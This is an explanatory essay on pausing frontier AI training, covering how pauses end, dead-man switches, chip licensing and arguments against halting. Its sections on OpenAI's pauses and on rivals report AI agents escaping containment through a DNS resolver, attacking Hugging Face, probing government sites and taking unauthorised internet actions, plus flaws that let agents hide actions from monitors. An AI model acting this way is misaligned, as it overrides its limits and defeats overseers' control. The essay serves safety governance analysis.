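In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The year would start on 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin, and he was willing to renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress. After two final Soviet tests in early November, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing. Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of 1959 and then let it expire, promising only to give notice before testing again.

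The expiry changed little at first, because the United States didn't want to be the country that restarted. The pause ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union set off more than 50 explosions in just over two months, including the largest in history, so it had probably been preparing for some time. The pause had lasted because each side expected the other to hold back, and the expiry date mattered much less.

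In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. This moratorium lapses unless members renew it by consensus, so any one of the more than 160 members can block renewal. India and South Africa have often questioned the moratorium, partly because it costs them revenue, and each renewal has given its critics a chance to bargain. In 2024 ministers extended it until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. They met in Cameroon that March but appear not to have agreed on another extension, which would mean the moratorium lapsed after almost 28 years. A lapse allows countries to charge these duties but doesn't require them to.

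In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for new "gain-of-function" experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The government set no end date, but said funding would resume once it had adopted a policy for reviewing these experiments. Its advisers made their recommendations in 2016, and it adopted the review rules and resumed funding in December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. The pause ended as planned, but it was easier to establish whether a policy existed than whether the experiments were safe.

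In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than it needed, and has stayed in place because lifting it takes the same majority. The commission promised to review the ban by 1990, but didn't arrange for it to end if the review was late or members disagreed. In 1994 the commission accepted a method for calculating safe catches, but never used it because members couldn't agree on how to supervise the hunting. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to some commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the following year and resumed whaling in its own waters.

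These four cases suggest that the number of parties who must agree matters as much as the design, though the cases are too few and too different to establish which design works best. Renewal is fragile when 160 countries each have a veto, and a ban that needs a three-quarters vote to lift can last for decades after its supporters have lost their original majority. Members who can't change such a rule may leave, as Japan did, and an AI developer could likewise leave a voluntary agreement.

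### The six-month pause that nobody adopted

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to start immediately, last at least six months, include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders. If the developers didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it.

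The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use that time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check, but they didn't make those rules a condition for restarting. If the rules had been unfinished in September 2023, developers could have resumed without violating the letter's wording.

No major developer adopted the pause, and no government imposed one, so nobody found out how it would have ended. Musk launched xAI that July. By the following March, Google and Anthropic had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

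Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed basing pauses on test results rather than dates. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop training it, withdraw it from use and hold back similar models. Other developers would do the same with their own similar models. They would all resume only after studying the danger, putting precautions in place and meeting set safety thresholds.

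Ending a pause when a safety threshold is met, rather than on a fixed date, would avoid pausing for six months over a problem that takes two weeks to solve, or restarting after six months with the problem unsolved. But this approach depends heavily on the thresholds, which Alaga and Schuett left open. They acknowledged that setting the threshold for starting a pause was one of the hardest parts of their plan. The threshold for ending one is at least as hard to set, because a developer has to show that a danger is gone.

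### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which the company discovered on 20 July 2026. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each kind of work whether and how to resume it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

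OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders had no promised end date to compare with the actual one. The largest planned run was still on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first. Much of the work on Astra also remained paused until engineers had moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

These conditions had no date attached. According to 杨's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, executives gave no estimate of how long the delay might last. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision came from accumulated research findings, not one decisive event. That makes the condition harder to define, because engineers can test a fix for a specific flaw, but "more evidence of alignment" has no obvious end point.

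Restarting one piece of work at a time avoids having to choose between a complete stop and a complete restart. But the work that resumed wasn't fully secure. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the improvements made after July had not been enough. An automatic stop also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

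On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its most capable models and had also stopped running them internally. This time it named two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also told reporters that it would restart only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

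OpenAI resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape and six days after announcing the pause. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models restarted. It is unclear whether this included the largest run, which had been on hold since August.

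OpenAI says it met both conditions. It had AI agents attack its training systems, and they found flaws in almost all the services that still had some connection to the outside. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened the network. It also replaced the pause with a narrower restriction, under which its frontier models will train without internet access until the company considers its safeguards good enough, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). Ending a pause with a narrower restriction, rather than a full return to earlier practice, is easier to accept for people who doubt that the danger has passed.

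The weakness is that OpenAI set the conditions, judged whether it had met them and told the public three weeks later. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its working safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this. The findings don't show that OpenAI restarted too soon, but outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't, and it had already restarted some work that summer on systems that turned out to have a vulnerability.

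OpenAI had suggested a stricter approach three days before it resumed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If OpenAI made this a firm rule, every run would in effect need renewed permission, and a stopped run would stay stopped until its documentation was finished. The company was still working on the framework and described full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal.

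### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. The delay applies only to that model's pretraining.

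Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). January is therefore the earliest that pretraining can begin. The delay was still running in early December, so it was too soon to tell whether it would end as announced.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei had also described sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Without Anthropic's original schedule, outsiders can't tell how much later the model will be. A pause in a run that has already started is easier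 to check, because at least the staff can see that it has stopped.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and new shares often swing widely, so the delay may not have caused the rise. But it didn't cause the collapse that a director might fear when voting for a pause.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on later models. The wait ends automatically, with no condition to meet. This suits a precaution that applies to every model, since nobody has to argue about each one. But if tests during those 14 days produced a worrying result, the research would still begin on day 15 unless somebody decided to extend the wait.

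### What an expiry date can do

People who would refuse an open-ended pause may accept one that expires. The director in the earlier example, who feared that a colleague would never agree to restart, might be one of them. In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, after the House of Representatives backed the ban by two votes. The time limit helped its sponsors win support, and with a margin that small, a permanent ban might well have failed.

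An expiry date makes people reconsider a pause. If a pause is open-ended, directors can leave a run stopped long after the reason has gone, because nobody has to put the question on the agenda. A government official who stopped a company's model to punish it for criticism could also leave it stopped. If the order expired every month, the official would have to give reasons for each renewal, which journalists and judges could then examine.

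However, renewal can become a formality. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which one person can do with a signature. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An expiry date may therefore force very little review of a pause that one chief executive controls, while a pause that needs the consent of many people may face so much review that it collapses.

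### What opponents can do with one

Opponents of an expiring pause only have to wait. The assault weapons ban expired in 2004 without a vote to repeal it. On the six-member board, three members who want to restart can agree to every meeting and ask for more information until the pause expires, without persuading anyone that the model is safe. If the members who support the pause know this, they may offer concessions to extend it, such as a longer run later in return for another two weeks of pause now.

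Developers can also use the pause to prepare. The burst of Soviet tests in 1961 suggests that pausing an activity may not stop the preparation for it. An AI company could spend a six-week training pause collecting data and designing a bigger run, then start it the day the pause ended. It would have lost less than six weeks, and safety staff would face a more capable model than the one they had been studying. This matters less if the company also moves people and chips to safety work, as OpenAI did in August.

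The most basic objection to automatic expiry is that safety work often takes longer than planned. If a team thinks it is as likely to need more than six weeks as less, a six-week pause ends too early half the time. A fixed end date can also encourage staff to declare the work finished before it is, much as FDA reviewers may have rushed approvals shortly before their deadlines.

Setting a condition for restarting avoids these problems but creates others. People who want to restart will press for an easy condition, and those who don't can keep finding new tests to run. If the condition is "the model is safe", there may never be enough evidence to satisfy everybody. A condition works best when it names something a tester can check, such as whether a particular escape route is closed. Even then, another route may be open, as OpenAI found in September.

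### Putting a date and a condition together

A board can combine a date and a condition in two ways. If the pause ends when the date arrives or the company meets the condition, whichever comes first, the run restarts by that date even if the safety work is unfinished. If the pause ends only when both have happened, the run can't restart before the date, as in Anthropic's delay. This protects the safety work, but the pause may never end if the company doesn't meet the condition.

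One compromise is to extend the pause automatically while the work is unfinished, up to a limit. Suppose the board pauses its run for four weeks, and the safety team has a 50% chance of finishing in each four-week period. If the pause ends on a fixed date, there is a 50% chance that the run restarts before the work is finished. If the board allows up to three automatic four-week extensions, the pause can last up to 16 weeks, and the chance that the work is unfinished at the end falls to about 6%. The pause lasts seven and a half weeks on average, because it ends as soon as a four-week check finds the work complete.

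This arrangement would work on a divided board because no one would need to find a fourth vote at each check. It would also reassure a director who feared an endless pause, though less than a fixed date would. But members would then argue about who does the checking. The checker should be someone who gains from neither result, such as an outside tester with access to the company's systems. The board would also need to name a deputy and treat the work as unfinished if the report is late. Otherwise, members who want to restart would gain from keeping the tester waiting.

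Anthropic hasn't published this much detail about its own delay. Amodei didn't name a test that the company must pass by January or an outsider who would judge the result. If its leaders disagree in January about whether progress is satisfactory, the outcome will depend on whether pretraining needs their approval to begin or goes ahead on schedule unless they extend the delay.

The board would still need a rule for the 6% of cases in which the work is unfinished after 16 weeks. It could let the run restart, keep it paused until four directors vote to lift the pause, or abandon the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. Directors are more likely to agree on a rule at the start than in week 15, when each of them will know which rule would give them the result they want.

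## How do dead-man switches work, and how do they fail?

A dead-man switch carries out a preset action when an expected signal from a responsible person fails to arrive. The action is usually a stop, though in an automatic retaliation system it is an attack. On an AI project, such a switch could end a training run without an order when the people in charge are asleep, missing or unable to agree. It can fail by stopping work for no good reason, by not acting when it should, or by accepting a signal from somebody who isn't paying attention. People can also defeat it on purpose.

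### From signal to stop

Suppose the company with the six-member board lets its training run continue only if its safety officer signs a renewal by 17:00 every Friday. The signature is the expected signal, and the interval is a week. If no signature arrives, a grace period begins. Software calls the officer and a deputy, and either can sign until 17:00 on Saturday. If neither signs, the software takes the automatic action of saving a checkpoint and stopping the run. The company also needs a way to reset the switch, such as a new signature with a written explanation of the missed one.

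Trains and computers use the same parts in different ways:

| Part | Train pedal or handle | Vigilance button | Computer watchdog timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signal | Constant pressure | A press of the button, or normal use of the controls | A regular message from the running program |
| Interval | None | Often a minute or more | Usually seconds or less |
| Grace period | Little or none | A warning light, then a buzzer | Usually none |
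| Automatic action | Cuts the power and brakes | Brakes | Restarts the computer |
| Reset | The driver takes the controls again | The driver responds, on some trains only after a full stop | The restarted program sends messages again |

A driver can hold a pedal down without thinking about it, so many trains also have a vigilance button that the driver must press every so often.

A watchdog timer is a small circuit that counts down from a set time, such as one second. The program resets the count each time it finishes a round of work. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer. Engineers use these timers in machines that are hard to reach, such as space probes, where a restart is better than a permanent halt. Software that restarts a crashed training run does a similar job.

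### The pedal at Waterfall

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers. The driver very probably collapsed soon afterwards, while the train was at full power. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the train reached a bend with a limit of 60 km/h at about 117 km/h and overturned. The driver and six passengers died.

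The train had a dead-man pedal and a dead-man handle, and the driver could use either. Releasing both would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, so pressing it too hard would also stop the train. But the driver weighed about 118 kg, and after he collapsed, the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in that position.

Investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others. Pressing a pedal into position took 84 to 96 newtons, about the weight of 9 kg. Keeping it there without triggering the brakes took 39 to 54 newtons, so resting legs needed to supply only about half the force of a deliberate press. In a simulator, police volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious and kept the pedal down with their legs alone.

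The pedal and handle worked correctly when investigators tested them after the crash, but the pedal measured force, which the railway had treated as proof that the driver was conscious. An instructor had reported the problem in November 1988. The manufacturer replied that it couldn't reproduce the fault, then conceded in 1991 that a driver of more than 115 kg could in theory hold the pedal down with the weight of their legs. The railway never fixed the fault, and its 90-day inspections couldn't have revealed it, because an engineer only pressed the pedal until a light came on.

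The railway also relied on a guard at the other end of the train, who had an emergency brake. Nobody had trained the guard to recognise a speeding train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. This guard realised something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

A vigilance button would probably have prevented the crash. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action and a signal near the bend. A study for the official inquiry concluded that the type of vigilance system on some of the railway's other trains would have braked in time to keep this train upright. But investigators warned that on another stretch of track, a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest system acted. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the time the harm takes to develop. A weekly renewal might stop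 a model that is becoming more dangerous over a month of training, but it can't stop an AI agent that does its damage in an afternoon.

### Signals that prove too little

The same weakness has appeared in cars. Tesla's Autopilot could steer by itself but needed a driver ready to take over, and the car checked for one by sensing hands on the wheel. After a fatal crash in May 2016, US investigators found that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel for long periods despite repeated warnings (Carrier Management, 2017). Even a hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver is watching the road. Some carmakers have added cameras and sensors that detect a drooping head, which is closer to measuring attention.

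Watchdog timers have this problem too. If a separate routine resets the timer, the main program can freeze while the resets continue, so programmers often allow a reset only after every important task has reported that it is still running. Some timers also treat a reset that arrives too early as a fault, because a program stuck in a loop may send resets continuously.

A safety officer who signs the same renewal form every Friday may soon sign it without reading it. The company could ask for information that changes each week, such as the latest test result and why it doesn't justify a stop, so that the officer can't reuse last week's answer. Each renewal would then take longer, which may lead to more missed deadlines. The officer would have to look at the result but could still misjudge it.

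The signal also determines which stalls the switch can catch. If one officer's signature is enough, the run continues through a three-to-three split on the board as long as the officer keeps signing. A company that wants the switch to deal with disagreement has to use the board's decision as the signal. If the signal is a fresh vote by four directors, for example, the run stops when the board is deadlocked as well as when its members are absent.

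### Flags under the desk

Some drivers in New South Wales defeated the pedal by wedging the pole of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators checked a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one. In eight, somebody had added a gum-like substance that would help hold a pole in place. Witnesses also described rubber bands and bags that kept the handle twisted. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the NSW Ministry of Transport thought drivers had probably made most of them. There was no evidence that the driver who died had ever used any of these methods.

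Drivers had complained about the dead-man controls and reported injuries similar to repetitive strain. That doesn't prove why some of them used flags, but a switch that is uncomfortable or often stops work needlessly gives people a reason to bypass it. On an AI project, an engineer tired of weekend calls could write a script that signs the renewal automatically. An AI agent with access to the renewal system could also send the signal itself, so the company should keep agents from accessing it.

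### Stops that don't happen

Sometimes the automatic action doesn't follow even though the signal is missing or an alarm has sounded. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee acknowledged an alert about a training run within three minutes, but the automatic stop didn't act and the run went on for about two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

Acknowledging an alert shows that somebody has seen it, not that they have acted on it. A safer design would silence the alarm but keep the countdown going until a person stopped the run or gave a reason to continue.

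Companies can find this kind of fault by testing the whole chain. A developer could withhold the signature for a small run once a month and check that its chips go idle. Testing only the alarm wouldn't show whether the chips stop. According to Stan, an order that California's governor signed on 18 September asks officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and to test it regularly.

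### Stops that nobody needed

A stricter switch catches more real stalls but also causes more accidental stops. Suppose one missed renewal stops the run, and the safety officer accidentally misses 1% of weekly renewals, perhaps because of a delayed flight or a forgotten password. The chance of no accidental misses in 52 weeks is 0.99^52, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance of at least one accidental stop in a year.

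If the run stops only after two misses in a row, the chance of a false stop falls to about 0.5%. In return, a real stall lasts a week longer before the switch acts. Other rules strike a different balance:

| Rule | Chance of a false stop in a year | Longest the run continues after the last signal |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly renewal, one miss stops the run | 41% | 7 days |
| Weekly renewal, two misses in a row | 0.5% | 14 days |
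| Weekly renewal, with one extra day for a deputy who corrects nine in ten accidental misses | 5% | 8 days |
| Daily renewal, three misses in a row | 0.04% | 3 days |

The daily rule looks best on both measures, but it needs 365 signatures a year, and people are likely to give each one less thought. A deputy is an easier improvement, since one extra day removes most of the false stops.

These figures assume that misses are independent, which they often aren't. An officer who is ill this Friday may still be ill next Friday, and a broken renewal system may stay broken. If the chance of a miss is 1% after a normal week but 30% after a missed one, the two-miss rule gives about a 14% chance of a false stop in a year, not 0.5%. Stopping only when two people who use separate systems both miss would protect against this better than waiting for one person to miss twice.

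### Permission that lapses

American politicians responded to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face by proposing kill switches, which somebody has to operate. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A Senate bill would leave control of the switch with the companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an international "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt frontier AI on demand. If the officials or executives in charge of any of these switches can't agree on whether to use it, the AI keeps running.

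A kill switch also has to reach every copy of a model. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which their developer may not control. Permission that lapses doesn't have this weakness, because a data centre that hears nothing stops anyway, just as a railway carriage brakes when its air hose bursts. (An expiring pause works the other way, since work restarts if nobody acts.)

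A company could introduce lapsing permission with its own software, but its own engineers could then switch it off. Some researchers want to put the rule into the chips, under the control of a regulator. *Offline licensing*, as they call it, would work in roughly this way:

1. The regulator issues a licence, a digital message that allows one chip to do a set amount of computing. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip can check the signature but can't forge one.
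2. The chip counts the work it does.
3. When it starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for another valid licence.
4. If it finds none, it halts until its owner gets a new one.

This version comes from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the option of slowing the chip instead of stopping it. The owner can receive licences on physical media, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

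Here, the interval between licence renewals is measured in operations rather than time. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second at full speed would do about 240 billion billion in a week. A licence for that many operations would last a week at full speed and two weeks at half speed, so chips used in a large training run would need renewal sooner than lightly used ones.

Chips could store spare licences to avoid needless interruptions, which involves the same trade-off as allowing two missed renewals. If each licence lasts a week and the chip holds three spares, it can run for up to four weeks after the regulator stops issuing licences. Allowing fewer spares would make a halt quicker but cause more needless interruptions.

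### How close are these chips?

Parts of the technology already exist. The 2024 design relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. According to the proposal, AI chips can already count clock cycles. They also probably have several internal clocks, which a chip could compare to detect tampering. But it is harder to stop a determined owner from interfering with the count than to count the work.

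Renewable licences were still a proposal in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as a "controllable pause button", but manufacturers would have to build the feature into future chips, probably under a law or treaty. Hardware protection would be harder to defeat than firmware but would take longer to develop. There was no public sign in 2026 that any government had required such licences, so a board facing a deadlock now would have to rely on its own software and staff.

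### Outages, abuse and evasion

A missed renewal can stop far more than intended. In December 2018 a digital certificate in Ericsson's network software expired, and tens of millions of mobile customers in Britain and Japan lost service for hours. Chip licences could fail on a similar scale if the regulator's systems went down for longer than the spare licences lasted. A simple count of operations doesn't distinguish training from serving customers, so a lapse could take existing services offline along with the disputed run. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would cause less disruption, but a developer with enough slow chips could continue training.

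Whoever issues the licences could punish a company or a foreign country by doing nothing. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Requiring signatures from several regulators would make abuse harder, but if all of them must sign, any one can stop the chips by withholding its signature. If only one needs to sign, a thief could issue licences with a single stolen key. Requiring signatures from any two of three regulators would protect the system against one stolen key or one missing regulator.

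Licences would make smuggled chips much less useful, since their permission to run would soon expire. They would not affect chips sold before the scheme began or made by companies outside it. An owner could also get licences for chips by saying they will serve customers and then use them for training, unless inspectors checked how the chips were used. And because the owner keeps the chips in its own building, it has years to look for a flaw in the counter, and the regulator may not learn if the owner finds one.

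## When is halting AI not the safe default?

Halting AI is not the safe default when people depend on a system already in use, or when defenders or safety researchers would lose something they need. These are reasons to keep existing models available, though people often use them to defend training new ones. Of the five arguments in the table, only the one about rivals directly supports further training, and it is strongest when only one developer would stop.

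| Argument against halting | What it supports if it is right |
|---|---|
| People depend on the model | Continuing to serve existing models, or arranging a substitute |
| Less careful rivals would take the lead | Continuing to train, unless the rivals stop too |
| Researchers and defenders need models | Continuing safety research and some defensive use |
| Chips and ideas pile up during a pause | Restarting in small steps |
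| A sudden stop destroys evidence or warns an attacker | Taking minutes or hours to stop in the right order |

### When people rely on the model

Withdrawing a model raises risk if people use it for something important, can't replace it quickly, and would suffer more from losing it than from leaving it on. Security teams are a good test case. AI has made software flaws much easier to find, and defenders have to fix them before attackers use them. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed 622 flaws, three times the record of 206 set a month earlier, according to the SANS Institute (2026).

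Defenders also have less time. Cyber Florida's *Florida Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Intelligence* (2026) cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that attackers got in through unpatched software in 31% of confirmed breaches. Unpatched software had overtaken stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Attackers used to need months to exploit a published flaw, but now they sometimes do it within hours. The US cybersecurity agency has shortened its patching deadlines for federal agencies, citing AI-automated attacks (Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*). Agencies had three days to patch two of the flaws in Microsoft's July update.

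In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some cyber defenders lost access to a model overnight. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They argued that the withdrawal hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

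They had a point about Mythos 5, since only trusted defenders had access to it. Fable 5 was open to the public, so attackers lost access as well. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder either attackers or defenders, since both could use the other models.

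Some security experts doubted that defenders needed even Mythos 5. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint, who thought the industry was too focused on finding flaws. His team used language models for the tedious parts of writing and analysing long reports, which many models can handle.

Both models had been out for only three days, so this case is little evidence of what happens when a developer withdraws one that people have used for years. Outages offer some further evidence. In June 2025 ChatGPT failed for many users for much of a day after a routine software update cut off some of its servers, and the main reported effect was interrupted work. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did more harm in July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and hospitals in several countries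 postponed operations and appointments. No similar hospital disruption seems to have been reported from the loss of a general-purpose AI model, but one could happen if emergency departments relied on a single model and its developer withdrew it overnight.

A developer can reduce this danger without leaving a suspect model on for everyone. After two weeks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted defenders, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a filter that sends blocked requests to an older model, so the user still gets an answer. A developer could similarly prepare an older model to take over if it has to withdraw a newer one completely.

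None of this supports the three of the six board members who want to continue their training run, because an unfinished model has no customers and the company's existing models can stay in service while the run is stopped.

### Would less careful rivals take the lead?

Anthropic argues in its safety policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A pause would make the world less safe in this way only if the other developers kept going, were less careful, and had enough time to catch up.

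How long rivals need to catch up depends on who pauses. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. But if all American developers stopped, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. A six-week national pause would use up roughly a ninth of that year. These are rough estimates by people who favour slowing down, but even the low estimate of the lead, four months, is longer than six weeks.

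A company that pauses alone has less time before others catch up. Its American competitors may be only weeks behind, and Chinese developers can keep learning from those competitors' models. But the company that gains may be about as careful as the one that paused. When OpenAI paused some of its training in summer 2026, Anthropic was one of the rivals best placed to benefit, and Anthropic taking the lead from OpenAI wouldn't obviously make the world less safe.

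Anthropic also paused some of its own training that summer. In mid-August it said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Some of that work was still on hold pending staff review or updated monitoring tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

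*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after incidents involving their own models, so it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic followed OpenAI. Some people in the industry instead credited the pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. Still, the two pauses probably overlapped, so OpenAI's closest competitor wasn't racing ahead for all of OpenAI's pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing", because nobody can count on a rival's next pause if each company decides case by case.

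Amodei's "Race to the Top" gives a reason to expect some imitation. He says companies copy one another's responsible practices because job candidates, customers and journalists notice them, and he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. If that works for safety research, it might work for pauses too, and the policy's argument would then be too pessimistic. But copying a pause sets a company back much more than copying a safety test. Amodei also believes the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and a long pause could end that lead.

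Governments may also follow one another's example. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might slow down after an American pause because it also wants AI to be safe. President Trump has ruled out going first, telling reporters in September that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon). If the lead is that large, it is also a reason to think the US could pause briefly and stay ahead.

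Poor security weakens the argument further. If foreign spies can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, hurrying to build a better one may give their government a better one too. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. That depends on companies using the time for security, and on China not making equally fast progress on its own.

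Anthropic's argument gives a developer a reason not to stop alone for long. It doesn't apply to a halt that also covers its rivals, and it is a weak argument against a pause of a few weeks by a developer that is months ahead.

### When researchers and defenders need models

Researchers can't fully study how an advanced model misbehaves if nobody is allowed to run it. Defenders may also need capable AI to detect and stop attacks by other AI. A halt that switched off every advanced model would therefore set back some of the work that could make a restart safe.

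Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has said that his company used AI to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models. He says these models could secure infrastructure, guard against rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing ahead no matter what seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

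Pachocki's argument supports training only if attackers will soon have models that today's defences can't handle. If every developer stopped, attackers wouldn't get new models either, except from secret projects, and defenders could use their existing models to fix flaws during the pause. If only one developer stopped, the argument would be stronger, but it would rely on the same assumptions about rivals.

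To study an existing model, researchers need its weights, some chips and a secure place to run it, but not a new training run. When OpenAI restarted its work piece by piece after the attack on Hugging Face, it built a more limited and secure way for models to execute code. This was slow and expensive, but it shows that a company can stop dangerous work without permanently shutting out its researchers.

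A badly drafted order can shut out safety researchers. The US order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Read literally, it would have stopped a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic from investigating the weakness that prompted the order. Anyone who orders a halt should specify who may still use the model and for what.

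Safety work can also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. So an exception for safety research needs to limit what the model can access.

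It also needs protection against companies that describe ordinary development as safety research. The two overlap, and an inspector would often struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from any computing they count towards a safety quota, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The quota might start at 5% of a company's computing power, to limit the harm if companies misused all of it, and rise to about 25% once the system worked.

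### What piles up during a pause

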